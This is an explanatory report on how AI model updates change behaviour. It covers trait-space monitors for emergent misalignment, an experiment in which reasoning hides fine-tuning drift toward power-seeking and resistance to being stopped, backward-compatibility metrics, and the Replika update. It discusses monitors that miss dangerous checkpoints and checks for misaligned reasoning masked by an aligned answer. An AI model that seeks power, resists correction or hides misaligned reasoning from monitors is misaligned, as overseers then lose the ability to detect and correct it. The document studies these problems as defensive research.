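A provider that wants to catch harmful changes needs internal readings that relate to the model's behaviour. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

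For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 internal readings on each side. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. They found these directions once, in the model before fine-tuning. At regular points during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged its internal numbers into a single arrow h̄, and measured how far it had moved along each direction:

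Δs = h̄(now)·d − h̄(start)·d

A statistical model then used the seven values to estimate how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers. The researchers counted a saved version as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. On training topics not used to fit the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

The size of the internal change was a poor predictor by itself of whether a model would give misaligned answers. In one comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The sensible advice moved Llama internally 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, and Qwen 65% as far. Yet across the four models tested, misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after sensible advice and reached 7 to 26% after dangerous advice. The monitor distinguished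 the two cases by the pattern of change across all seven traits.

The monitor also gave little early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same check in sixteen, and afterwards in four. It needed recalibrating for some new models. Its main version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16% of them after recalibration. Recalibration did not make it reliable when the starting model was already misaligned.

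### Kaplan's experiment with reasoning on and off

In October 2026, Kaplan used the same trait readings to test whether internal changes show up in what a model says. He tested two open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. He fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions, keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed and varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

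He then put three sets of test questions to each version. The first measured self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't require. The second measured whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets each had 30 questions in six wordings. The third had 35 clearly harmful requests, which the model should refuse. A separate language model classified the replies.

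To measure chance variation, Kaplan first sampled every version twice and compared the two samples, whose true difference is zero. On self-interest, the measured differences averaged 0.6 percentage points over 40 versions and configurations, and a typical difference was about 3 points in size. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama.

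The table shows results for Qwen. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Brackets show 95% intervals where Kaplan reports them. The internal reading is for power-seeking, given as a share of the shift at 100% harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training | Internal reading | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on / off |
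|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.6) | −4.7 | 0% / 8% |
| 50% | 49% | −0.9 (−3.3 to +1.5) | −15.0 | 0% / 25% |
| 75% | 71% | −1.2 (−3.2 to +1.4) | −30.4 (−39.7 to −21.2) | 2% / 42% |
| 90% | 94% | −8.7 (−13.6 to −4.2) | −36.1 | 4% / 51% |
| 100% | 100% | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) | −42.9 (−53.5 to −31.7) | 7% / 54% |

With reasoning on, a tester would have seen nothing wrong until the harmful share reached 90%. But the internal measurement had been rising since 25%, and with reasoning off, the same weights gave clearly worse answers from 50%. The drift at 25% is less certain because its 90% interval, −9.2 to +0.3, includes zero.

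Llama behaved more like Qwen with reasoning off. Its self-interest drift was about 19 points at 75% harmful and 31 at 100%. Kaplan's description of Llama's internal readings and behaviour as moving together is only roughly true. At 75% harmful, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, but the drift in answers only about 61%.

The individual trait readings, like the monitor's raw movement, changed in response to harmless training. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading without making its self-interest answers worse. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful advice. Someone who saw only that reading could have rejected the harmless version.

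Training on correct advice did seem to weaken Qwen's refusals, though, as it had Llama's. Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off and by 9 points, within the noise, with reasoning on. Kaplan had not planned this comparison and it used only 35 questions, but it matters for ordinary updates because providers don't set out to train on harmful advice.

These findings call for caution because the study is a first-version preprint by one author, on two small models, with drift that he induced on purpose. He did not test any provider's update. For most shares of harmful data, he did only one training run. The runs with reasoning on also used different server instances, and measurements of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between instances. That difference is too small to explain the 30-point gap between reasoning on and off, but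 it is as large as the drift he was trying to rule out at lower shares.

### Why reasoning might hide a change

Even a little reasoning reduced the drift. When Kaplan capped Qwen's reasoning at 256 tokens, roughly a few sentences, the drift at 75% harmful fell from 21 points to 5. Longer reasoning reduced it little further. At 100% harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about half the drift.

He also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence. At 75% harmful, drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. So the content of the reasoning probably matters. It is less clear whether filler helps at all, since only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning gave an interval that excluded zero.

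Kaplan found little sign of one worrying possibility, that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then wrote a good one to cover it up. In the 75% version, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in 6 of 349 cases.

He offers three other explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore the effects of its original safety training. Finally, reasoning makes every version more aligned, which leaves less room at the top of the scale for differences to show, although this could not hide a 30-point gap. Fine-tuning on harmful examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, and reasoning might not hide as much drift after such training.

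Other studies suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and how its developer trained it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of Qwen3, an earlier family, without changing the weights. Reasoning made unsafe answers more common at every size. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase was not quite statistically significant. In the safety-direction study, too, about 40% of replies that used extended thinking were harmful, compared with 2 to 4% of those that did not. The models may have reasoned more on requests that were already harder to refuse, so reasoning may not have caused that whole gap.

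*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal numbers at the start of its reasoning strongly indicate whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often changes little. This fits Kaplan's finding that a short burst of reasoning produces most of the effect, but it fits less well with the gap between real reasoning and filler.

### A change that surfaces months later

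Users could notice a change months after the training that caused it. Suppose a provider retrains an assistant in January and its habits shift, but users notice nothing because it reasons before every reply. In June the provider turns reasoning off for short messages to save money. The assistant suddenly becomes less careful, and anyone looking for the cause will start with the June change, even though the problem came from the January training.

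This is an inference from Kaplan's results, which compare settings side by side and don't follow a deployed assistant over time. The hidden drift hardly changed between 4,096 and 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so shortening long reasoning would probably expose little of it. His figures suggest that removing reasoning entirely would expose far more.

When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, it explained the change in the product and later added startup notices and a selector, but most users stayed on the medium default. Fortune (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" a month earlier, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons about each task. At the time of the report, subscribers to the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default effort. Anthropic's account does not suggest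 that the lower effort exposed an older shift in the weights.

Adaptive reasoning could make such a shift harder to identify. If an assistant reasons before answering a tax question but responds to a casual remark immediately, an earlier change could appear in small talk and stay hidden in serious work. Two users could then describe their own conversations accurately and still disagree about whether the assistant had changed.

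### Whether internals need to stay the same

A provider could reasonably keep behaviour consistent and let the internals change freely. Replies are what affect users, and the rotation argument proves that internal change can be harmless. Brains seem to work this way too. Braun and colleagues point to recordings from several species in which patterns of neural activity drift over time, and argue that perception and behaviour can stay stable. A strict limit on internal movement would also block useful updates. For example, training on sensible sports advice moved Llama's internals most of the distance that training on dangerous sports advice did.

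Nobody can observe all of a model's behaviour, which weakens this position. Kaplan's 75% version, for example, passes with reasoning on and fails with it off. Someone who cares only about behaviour can answer that the test should have covered both settings. In this case, testing both would have revealed the failure without anyone looking inside the model.

Comparing models' outputs on test questions is less helpful for predicting their behaviour in situations nobody thought to test. Braun and colleagues changed only how digit-recognition networks responded to input directions that never occurred in the data. The networks' outputs on that data stayed the same, but the networks became more sensitive to input noise. Similarly, two assistants could agree on every test question but respond differently to an unusual message from a real user.

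Keeping a model's internal representations stable would offer some protection here. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that two representations similar enough to preserve the same information about the input also support the same tasks that depend on that information. The reverse doesn't hold, because two representations can support one task equally well while discarding different information that the task doesn't need. If a provider tested an update only for medical accuracy, the updated model could keep everything relevant to drug doses but lose the information it used to detect that a user was exhausted.

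Internal differences can also matter when a model is next changed. Braun and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks with identical outputs and found that some deteriorated faster than others. Quantisation disturbs weights in a loosely similar way, so two versions that answer alike at full precision might differ once a provider quantises them. Their experiment did not test this on language models.

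Even so, keeping the representations stable would not be enough. The proof concerns what a later stage could read from them, and retraining may change what that stage does read or how it responds. Keeping internals stable can also have drawbacks. The safety-direction study penalised movement along a direction associated with safety while training models to reason. This restored safe replies in its 7-billion-parameter model, but the model also went back to behaving like the base version, which had never used extended thinking.

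Consistent behaviour in the settings people use is the better goal for users, and internal readings are most useful for deciding where to look for failures. Nghiem and colleagues propose their monitor as a lightweight check that triggers fuller behavioural tests. Kaplan recommends training a second version without the questionable data, so that testers can separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Kaplan also recommends running both versions with reasoning on and off. An outside tester can do the on-and-off comparison without access to the weights if the service lets them turn reasoning off.

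## Keeping answers right from one version to the next

People who use an AI system learn over time when to rely on it and when to check its answers. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if it makes the system more accurate overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. She uses the predictions to decide who gets a costly support programme. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about patients the old version got right.

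Backward compatibility is how often a new version stays right where the old one was right and users relied on it. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical doctor, and they also tested it on people.

### An experiment with a more accurate assistant

The researchers built an online game in which paid workers decided whether box-like objects were defective. For each object, an AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. The player could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Because the true answers were random, players could not get better at judging the objects. They could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

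Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Halfway through the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, it still made mistakes on the same kind of object. For others, it made mistakes on only part of the old group, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the rest, it made mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly.

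Players who got this incompatible version did worse than players who kept the original, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Compatible updates raised players' scores.

The game's payoffs help to explain this result. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds the old version is right 800 times and the new one 850 times. The new version gets 60 of the old right answers wrong and corrects 110 of the old mistakes. A player who knows the old version's mistakes perfectly accepts its 800 right answers, computes the rest and earns $32. If she carries on in the same way after the update, she accepts 740 right answers and 60 wrong ones:

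740 × 4 − 60 × 16 = 2,000 cents, or $20

Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $34. A player who accepts everything gains immediately, going from $0 to $10. The update therefore hurts the player who had learned the most about the old version and helps the one who had learned nothing.

The size of the loss depends on the game's harsh penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the careful player's earnings would fall to $27.20. But the game also made relearning easy by showing the result after every round. The doctor might not find out for weeks that a prediction was wrong, and a person who asks an assistant about tax might never find out.

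### What counts as a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues define compatibility for one user first. Let old(x) and new(x) be the two versions' recommendations for a case x. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the system on that case, and let A(x, u) be true if u is the right action. An update is locally compatible if, for every x:

if m(x) and A(x, old(x)), then A(x, new(x))

Wherever the user trusted the system and the old version was right, the new version must also be right. It may make new mistakes on cases where the user would have checked anyway.

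A provider with millions of users can't track what each of them trusts. A globally compatible update meets a stricter condition without m, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Such an update is locally compatible for every possible user, but few real updates achieve this. The researchers therefore use a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

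In the 1,000 rounds above, C is 740 ÷ 800, or 0.925.

Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every classifier, but the average compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a classifier predicting hospital deaths, where the new version got wrong an average of 60% of the cases the old one had got right. With only 200 examples, the old versions probably got some of their right answers by luck, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a modern assistant would lose a right answer.

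### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The 1,000 rounds divide up like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 (negative flips) |
| Old version wrong | 110 (positive flips) | 90 |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They divide the flips by all cases, which gives 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%. This second rate equals 1 − C.

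The choice of definition can greatly change the measured rate. In one of Sheng and Lu's comparisons, a newer Mistral model got wrong 248 of the 449 maths problems that its predecessor had solved, or 55.2%. Those 248 problems are only about 5% of the full 5,000-problem test. The larger figure is more relevant to someone who had learned which problems the old model could solve.

Flips also occur when an update brings no improvement. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images without changing the average accuracy.

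More accurate models make fewer errors and so can produce fewer flips, so Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate. They divide the observed rate by the rate expected if the two versions made mistakes independently. In the worked example, the old version is right 80% of the time and the new one is wrong 15% of the time, so the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%. The observed rate is 6%, half the expected rate, so the relative rate is 50%.

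Language models add another complication because their replies are sampled at random. If an unchanged model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, asking it twice gives a right answer and then a wrong one 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A tester who compared single replies would count these as negative flips. Sheng and Lu avoid this by always taking the most probable next token, which makes the answers repeatable, although users of a chat app normally get sampled ones. They also cite work by Cacioli, who samples repeatedly from each version to separate real changes from chance.

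### Changes that flips miss

A summary or a letter can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. Even in a multiple-choice test, the negative flip rate does not count some changes that a user might notice. If the right answer is C, and the old version chose A but the new one chooses B, the change is neither a positive nor a negative flip.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that such changes matter because users may have worked out how to cope with a familiar mistake. Someone who knows that an assistant always forgets to add sales tax can add it themselves, but a new mistake may catch them out. Their extended measure counts a case if:

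new(x) is wrong, and new(x) ≠ old(x)

The extended rate includes every ordinary negative flip. If the new version gave a different wrong answer to 40 of the 90 questions that both versions got wrong, the extended rate in the example would be (60 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 10%.

For open-ended text, they score each version's output against a reference written by a person and take the difference:

D(x) = S(new(x), reference) − S(old(x), reference)

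S can be any measure of similarity. For summaries, they use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. A case counts as a regression if D is below zero. Counting regressions treats a tiny drop the same as a large one, so they also report the average size of the drops.

After fine-tuning to summarise dialogues, Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models had almost identical average scores (32.1 and 32.3), but Llama 2's summary scored lower than Llama 1's in 49% of cases. Many of those summaries were probably just as good but scored lower because they shared fewer words with the reference summary. Word overlap can also miss serious errors, since a summary that names the wrong person may still share most of its words with the reference.

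### Training the new version to keep old answers

The simplest remedy is to make new mistakes more expensive during training. Normally a classifier's loss, L, is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right:

L_c = L + λ·D, where D = L if the old version was right, and 0 otherwise

With λ = 1, a mistake on one of these cases counts twice. Raising λ gives developers a range of models with different balances between compatibility and accuracy. On the three prediction tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a greater loss.

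The same kind of penalty did less well on image classifiers. Yan and colleagues found that it reduced negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and increased them from 7.8% to 11.1% on a set of wildlife images. They say it was hard to find a penalty weight large enough to help without making the model memorise the training examples.

**Distillation from the old model.** Yan and colleagues had more success by training the new model to imitate the old one's scores for every possible label, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. They call this focal distillation. For each image, they add the following to the normal loss:

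(α + β·[old version right]) × ½‖scores_new − scores_old‖²

The bracket equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With their preferred settings, α = 1 and β = 5, imitation has a weight of 6 on images the old model got right and 1 on the others. When they trained the same design twice on ImageNet, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

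Bansal and colleagues had found that imitating the old model worked worse than penalising new errors. Their result may differ from Yan and colleagues' because their old classifiers had learned from 200 examples and had unreliable confidence scores, whereas Yan and colleagues' old and new models were about equally good. An old model's detailed scores are worth copying only if that model is reasonably accurate.

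Averaging the outputs of many models reduced flips further. When the old and new systems had 16 networks each, the flip rate fell to 1.70%. But the new system had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, and running every network for every image would be too expensive for most large services.

**Weight interpolation.** Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mix the two versions' weights. They fine-tune the old model on both the old and new data, then average each weight with its previous value:

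W = αW_old + (1 − α)W_new

If a weight was 0.6 in the old model and 0.8 in the new one, setting α to 0.25 gives 0.75. Developers can try different values of α without retraining, and the finished model takes no more compute to run. Schumann and colleagues suggest that adjusting α would let a provider respond quickly if users complained about new errors.

The researchers tested interpolation on a classifier that sorts banking questions by intent. Full retraining from the original pre-trained model gave 3.0% negative flips. Starting from the old classifier instead reduced this to 1.6%, and interpolation reduced it to 0.8%. Accuracy was 86.2% with full retraining and 85.5% with interpolation, a difference within the researchers' margin of error. Of six experiments, only the one that added a new category to a news classifier showed no reduction in flips from interpolation compared with full retraining.

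The method depends on the new model starting from the old one's weights. Two separately trained networks can have similar abilities but very different weights, as the rotation example showed, and averaging those weights may work badly. When Schumann and colleagues interpolated between their old model and one retrained from the original pre-trained weights, most of the mixtures had low accuracy. Simple interpolation is therefore poorly suited to replacing an assistant with a newly trained successor.

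**Compatibility adapters.** Echterhoff and colleagues' method, also called MUSCLE, deals with the replacement of the underlying language model. An adapter is a relatively small set of extra weights that specialises a large model for a task while the model's own weights stay fixed. The method has four steps:

1. Train an adapter for the task on the old base model and another on the new one.
2. Copy the new model's adapter to use as a starting point.
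3. Run the task's training examples through it and check its most probable choice for each next token.
4. If the choice is right, train the copy towards the new model's probabilities. If it is wrong, train it towards the old model's.

Only the new base model and the finished adapter have to run when someone uses the system. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (72.7% to 72.9%) but caused negative flips (right answers becoming wrong) on 10.3% of questions. The compatibility adapter cut negative flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

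Some of that 40% reduction came from the model making fewer mistakes. The relative rate, which accounts for this, fell by roughly a fifth, from about 52% to 41%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because the adapter combined knowledge from both models.

The method did little for large upgrades. When Microsoft's Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, the adapter lowered the new model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0% and hardly changed its flip rate. The experiments did not cover updates that change the tokens a model uses, such as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

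**Constrained preference training.** Preference training teaches a model to give replies that people like, but it can spoil replies that were already good. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that could answer "What are the toughest questions in the world?" before preference training but avoided answering afterwards. The paper's method detects such cases during training and steers the model back toward its earlier behaviour.

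How it detects them depends on the type of training. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model scores a reply from the original model and one from the model in training. If the original reply scores higher by more than a small margin, ε, FlipGuard treats the case as a negative flip. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. There, FlipGuard checks whether the preferred reply y to a message x has become less probable:

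log p_original(y | x) − log p_new(y | x) > ε

When the condition holds, an extra term in the loss, −γ·log p_new(y | x), pushes the probability of the better reply back up. The weight γ is small, usually 0.01, so that the term doesn't overwhelm the preference training.

On a general set of prompts, FlipGuard reduced the share of replies that got worse after DPO from 39.9% to 31.9%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Applying the extra term to every case, without checking for flips, gave 32.2%, so the check added little in this test. It made a bigger difference in some other tests.

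FlipGuard also lowered the model's reasoning score on a test of multi-turn conversation. On a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, FlipGuard reduced the share of replies that GPT-4 Turbo judged worse, but it also reduced the share judged better, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. For the same model after ordinary DPO, GPT-4 Turbo rated 39.9% of replies as worse than before, Llama 3 70B rated 24.1% as worse, and a reward model rated 55.9% as worse. A flip rate for open-ended replies therefore means little unless the provider names the judge.

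Researchers tested all these methods on classifiers or on language models far weaker than today's assistants. Work on them continues, and Sheng and Lu cite margin-preserving training, a 2026 method by Ricci and colleagues. All the methods except preference training also need training data with known right answers, so they are easier to apply to tax rules than to advice about a difficult conversation.

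### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could predict which right answers an update would turn wrong, they could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested such prediction on six pairs of openly available models and six benchmarks. Five pairs were updates within one family, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. They treated the sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger. The table gives the ranges for the five same-family pairs, with flips as a share of the questions the old model got right.

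| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy change (points) | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | Competition maths | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

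Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. The rates for GPQA are hard to interpret because the models did little better than guessing, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and none used a reasoning phase. Larger assistants that reason before answering may have very different rates.

The researchers tried to predict flips from several signals:

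- how confident the new model is in its own answer
- how much the update changed the probability of a given piece of text (likelihood drift)
- how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are, using a measure called KL divergence
- how far the models' internal numbers moved, measured by the angle between them in the last layer (representation drift)

They scored each signal by how often it ranked a random negative flip above a random answer that stayed right. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1. They then checked whether the other signals improved on the new model's confidence alone.

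No signal worked best everywhere. Confidence did well on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.82 to 0.85, and was usually enough for school maths. Likelihood drift and KL divergence more often helped on competition maths and programming. Confidence may have been less useful for programming because one wrong line can make a confident-looking program fail. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are uncertain because each pair had only 10 to 40 flips.

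Representation drift was just as inconsistent. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, adding one version of it improved the score on competition maths by 0.135, but adding representation drift on MMLU-Pro lowered the score by 0.046. The researchers could calculate it for only three pairs of models, because in the other pairs the two models' lists of internal numbers differed in length. A harmless rotation of those numbers could also cause false alarms.

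Earlier studies disagreed about KL divergence too. According to Sheng and Lu, in 2025 Shenfeld and colleagues found that it reliably predicted how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, while Chen and colleagues found it of limited use. Both studies looked at average forgetting in controlled experiments, which is easier to predict than which answer will go wrong after a real update.

The scores above also apply only when someone already knows the old answer was right, which is often not the case in daily use. Without that knowledge, confidence on MMLU-Pro scored only 0.59 to 0.63. Low confidence then also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, and going back to the old model wouldn't help with those.

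### Sending risky questions back to the old model

Selective fallback keeps the old model running and sends it the questions on which the new one seems most likely to have got worse. This can prevent errors but also introduce them, because only the new model gets some of those questions right.

In the 1,000-question example, sending a random 100 questions to the old model would on average repair 6 negative flips and lose 11 positive ones, leaving 5 more wrong answers. If the provider instead used a signal to choose questions that included 24 negative flips and 15 positive ones, it would gain 9 right answers. The signal has to tell the two kinds of flip apart, which disagreement between the models alone can't do.

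Sheng and Lu tried sending 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. The clearest success was on HumanEval, for an update to Google's Gemma models. Fallback based on KL divergence repaired 29.4% of negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 problems. Fallback based on confidence repaired none. In a test on Llama models, fallback based on likelihood drift repaired 30.8% of flips but lost as many right answers elsewhere, so accuracy didn't change.

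On school maths with Qwen models, fallback based on confidence repaired more flips than fallback based on KL divergence (40.0% against 26.7%). The KL-based fallback also slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers chose their signals after seeing the results, but a provider would have to choose in advance.

Cost is another obstacle. The provider has to maintain the old model, and if it uses a signal that compares the two versions, it has to run both on every question, including the 90% that the new model ends up answering. This cost is easier to justify for a medical service with a few thousand important questions a day than for a free chatbot.

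### Whether compatibility holds back improvement

Training a new model to agree with the old one may preserve the old one's mistakes and give up some of the improvement. The definition of compatibility doesn't require this, since it protects only answers that were right, but some methods do it anyway. Focal distillation worked best when the new model also imitated the old one on images the old one had got wrong, with less weight on those images.

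Yan and colleagues' results also show that some improvement was lost. When they replaced a small image network with a larger one, focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the new model's error rate from 25.85% to 26.53%. Positive flips must therefore have fallen from 9.28% to 6.63%. For every 10,000 images, the method prevented about 200 new mistakes but left about 265 more old mistakes uncorrected.

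Whether that is a good trade depends on how users behave. Suppose that in the earlier game a more compatible update causes 30 negative flips instead of 60, but only 70 positive flips instead of 110, so it gets 840 answers right instead of 850. While the careful player keeps her old habits, she earns $26 per 1,000 rounds with the compatible update and $20 with the ordinary one. Once she has learned the new pattern, she earns $33.60 with the compatible update and $34 with the ordinary one. The ordinary update leaves her better off only if she plays more than 15 rounds after learning the new pattern for every round she played on old habits.

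The case for compatibility is therefore strongest when people rely on answers without checking them, rarely get feedback and face frequent updates. Echterhoff and colleagues' method also helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. An ordinary update then causes plenty of disruption for little gain, and a provider can reduce the disruption without giving up much.

The objection is more convincing when the old model was weak. Phi 1 had so few right answers in maths that preserving them was not worth a three-point loss of accuracy. New users have no old habits to protect, and people who check every answer lose little from a negative flip. A large enough gain in accuracy can also justify some disruption. For such cases, Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends explaining to users how the model has changed. But Bansal and colleagues warn that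 updates may be too frequent for people to keep relearning, and the changes too complicated to summarise.

Deliberately keeping wrong answers the same is harder to defend, because a familiar mistake helps only users who know it is a mistake. If a model always leaves out sales tax, users who know this can add it themselves, but consistency doesn't help someone who has been trusting a wrong drug dose. Echterhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could pass the old model's biases on to the new one, but they did not test for this.

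Some answers should change even though they were once right. If a tax rate rises in April, a new model that repeats the March answer is wrong. Providers therefore need to recheck the answers they use for compatibility training before each update, or they will train the new model to give outdated information.

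## What makes it the same assistant to its user

An assistant can still give all the right answers after an update and yet seem like a different assistant. Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether to leave her job and sell candles. The old version makes a joke, tells her in two short paragraphs that the plan isn't financially viable, and mentions the baby she is expecting in May. The updated version might reach the same verdict in a solemn page of bullet points. It might still joke but call the plan brilliant. Or it might joke and question the finances but know nothing about the baby.

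An assistant that starts answering with a page of bullet points has lost its old manner, meaning its tone, humour and the length of its replies. One that starts praising a bad plan has different values and judgement, which cover what it refuses and when it disagrees. One that forgets the user's baby has lost shared history, which the app's memory normally supplies.

Research on how people judge one another suggests that some of these losses matter more than others. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies in which people gave moral traits the most weight when deciding whether someone was still the same person. Changes in morality or personality mattered more than changes in memories or desires, and the same pattern appeared in how people saw loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. By that ranking, the assistant's praise for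 the candle plan should bother the woman more than its forgetting about the baby. But memory may count for more in an assistant, because a relative who loses their memory still has the same face and voice, while an assistant has only its replies.

### The Replika update

The app Replika gives each user an AI companion, and roughly half of its users have a romantic relationship with theirs. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, so companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

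Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction as identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the assistant is no longer the same one after an update. They ran two surveys, an analysis of Reddit posts and two experiments.

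The surveys measured how attached users were to their Replika companions. In the first, 101 users rated their companion as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than a close friend, though less so than a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. They gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the app less. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, where the most attached users probably gather.

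The researchers collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. The negative share of posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly around a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts that used terms related to poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

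Some of this anger was about money. Erotic role play was a paid feature, and posts mentioning refunds went from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, to see how much of the sadness concerned the companion. Sixty expressed explicit sadness about changes in the user's Replika, and 40 about having lost the Replika altogether. So some of the sad users were upset about a companion that they still considered theirs.

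### What the experiments changed

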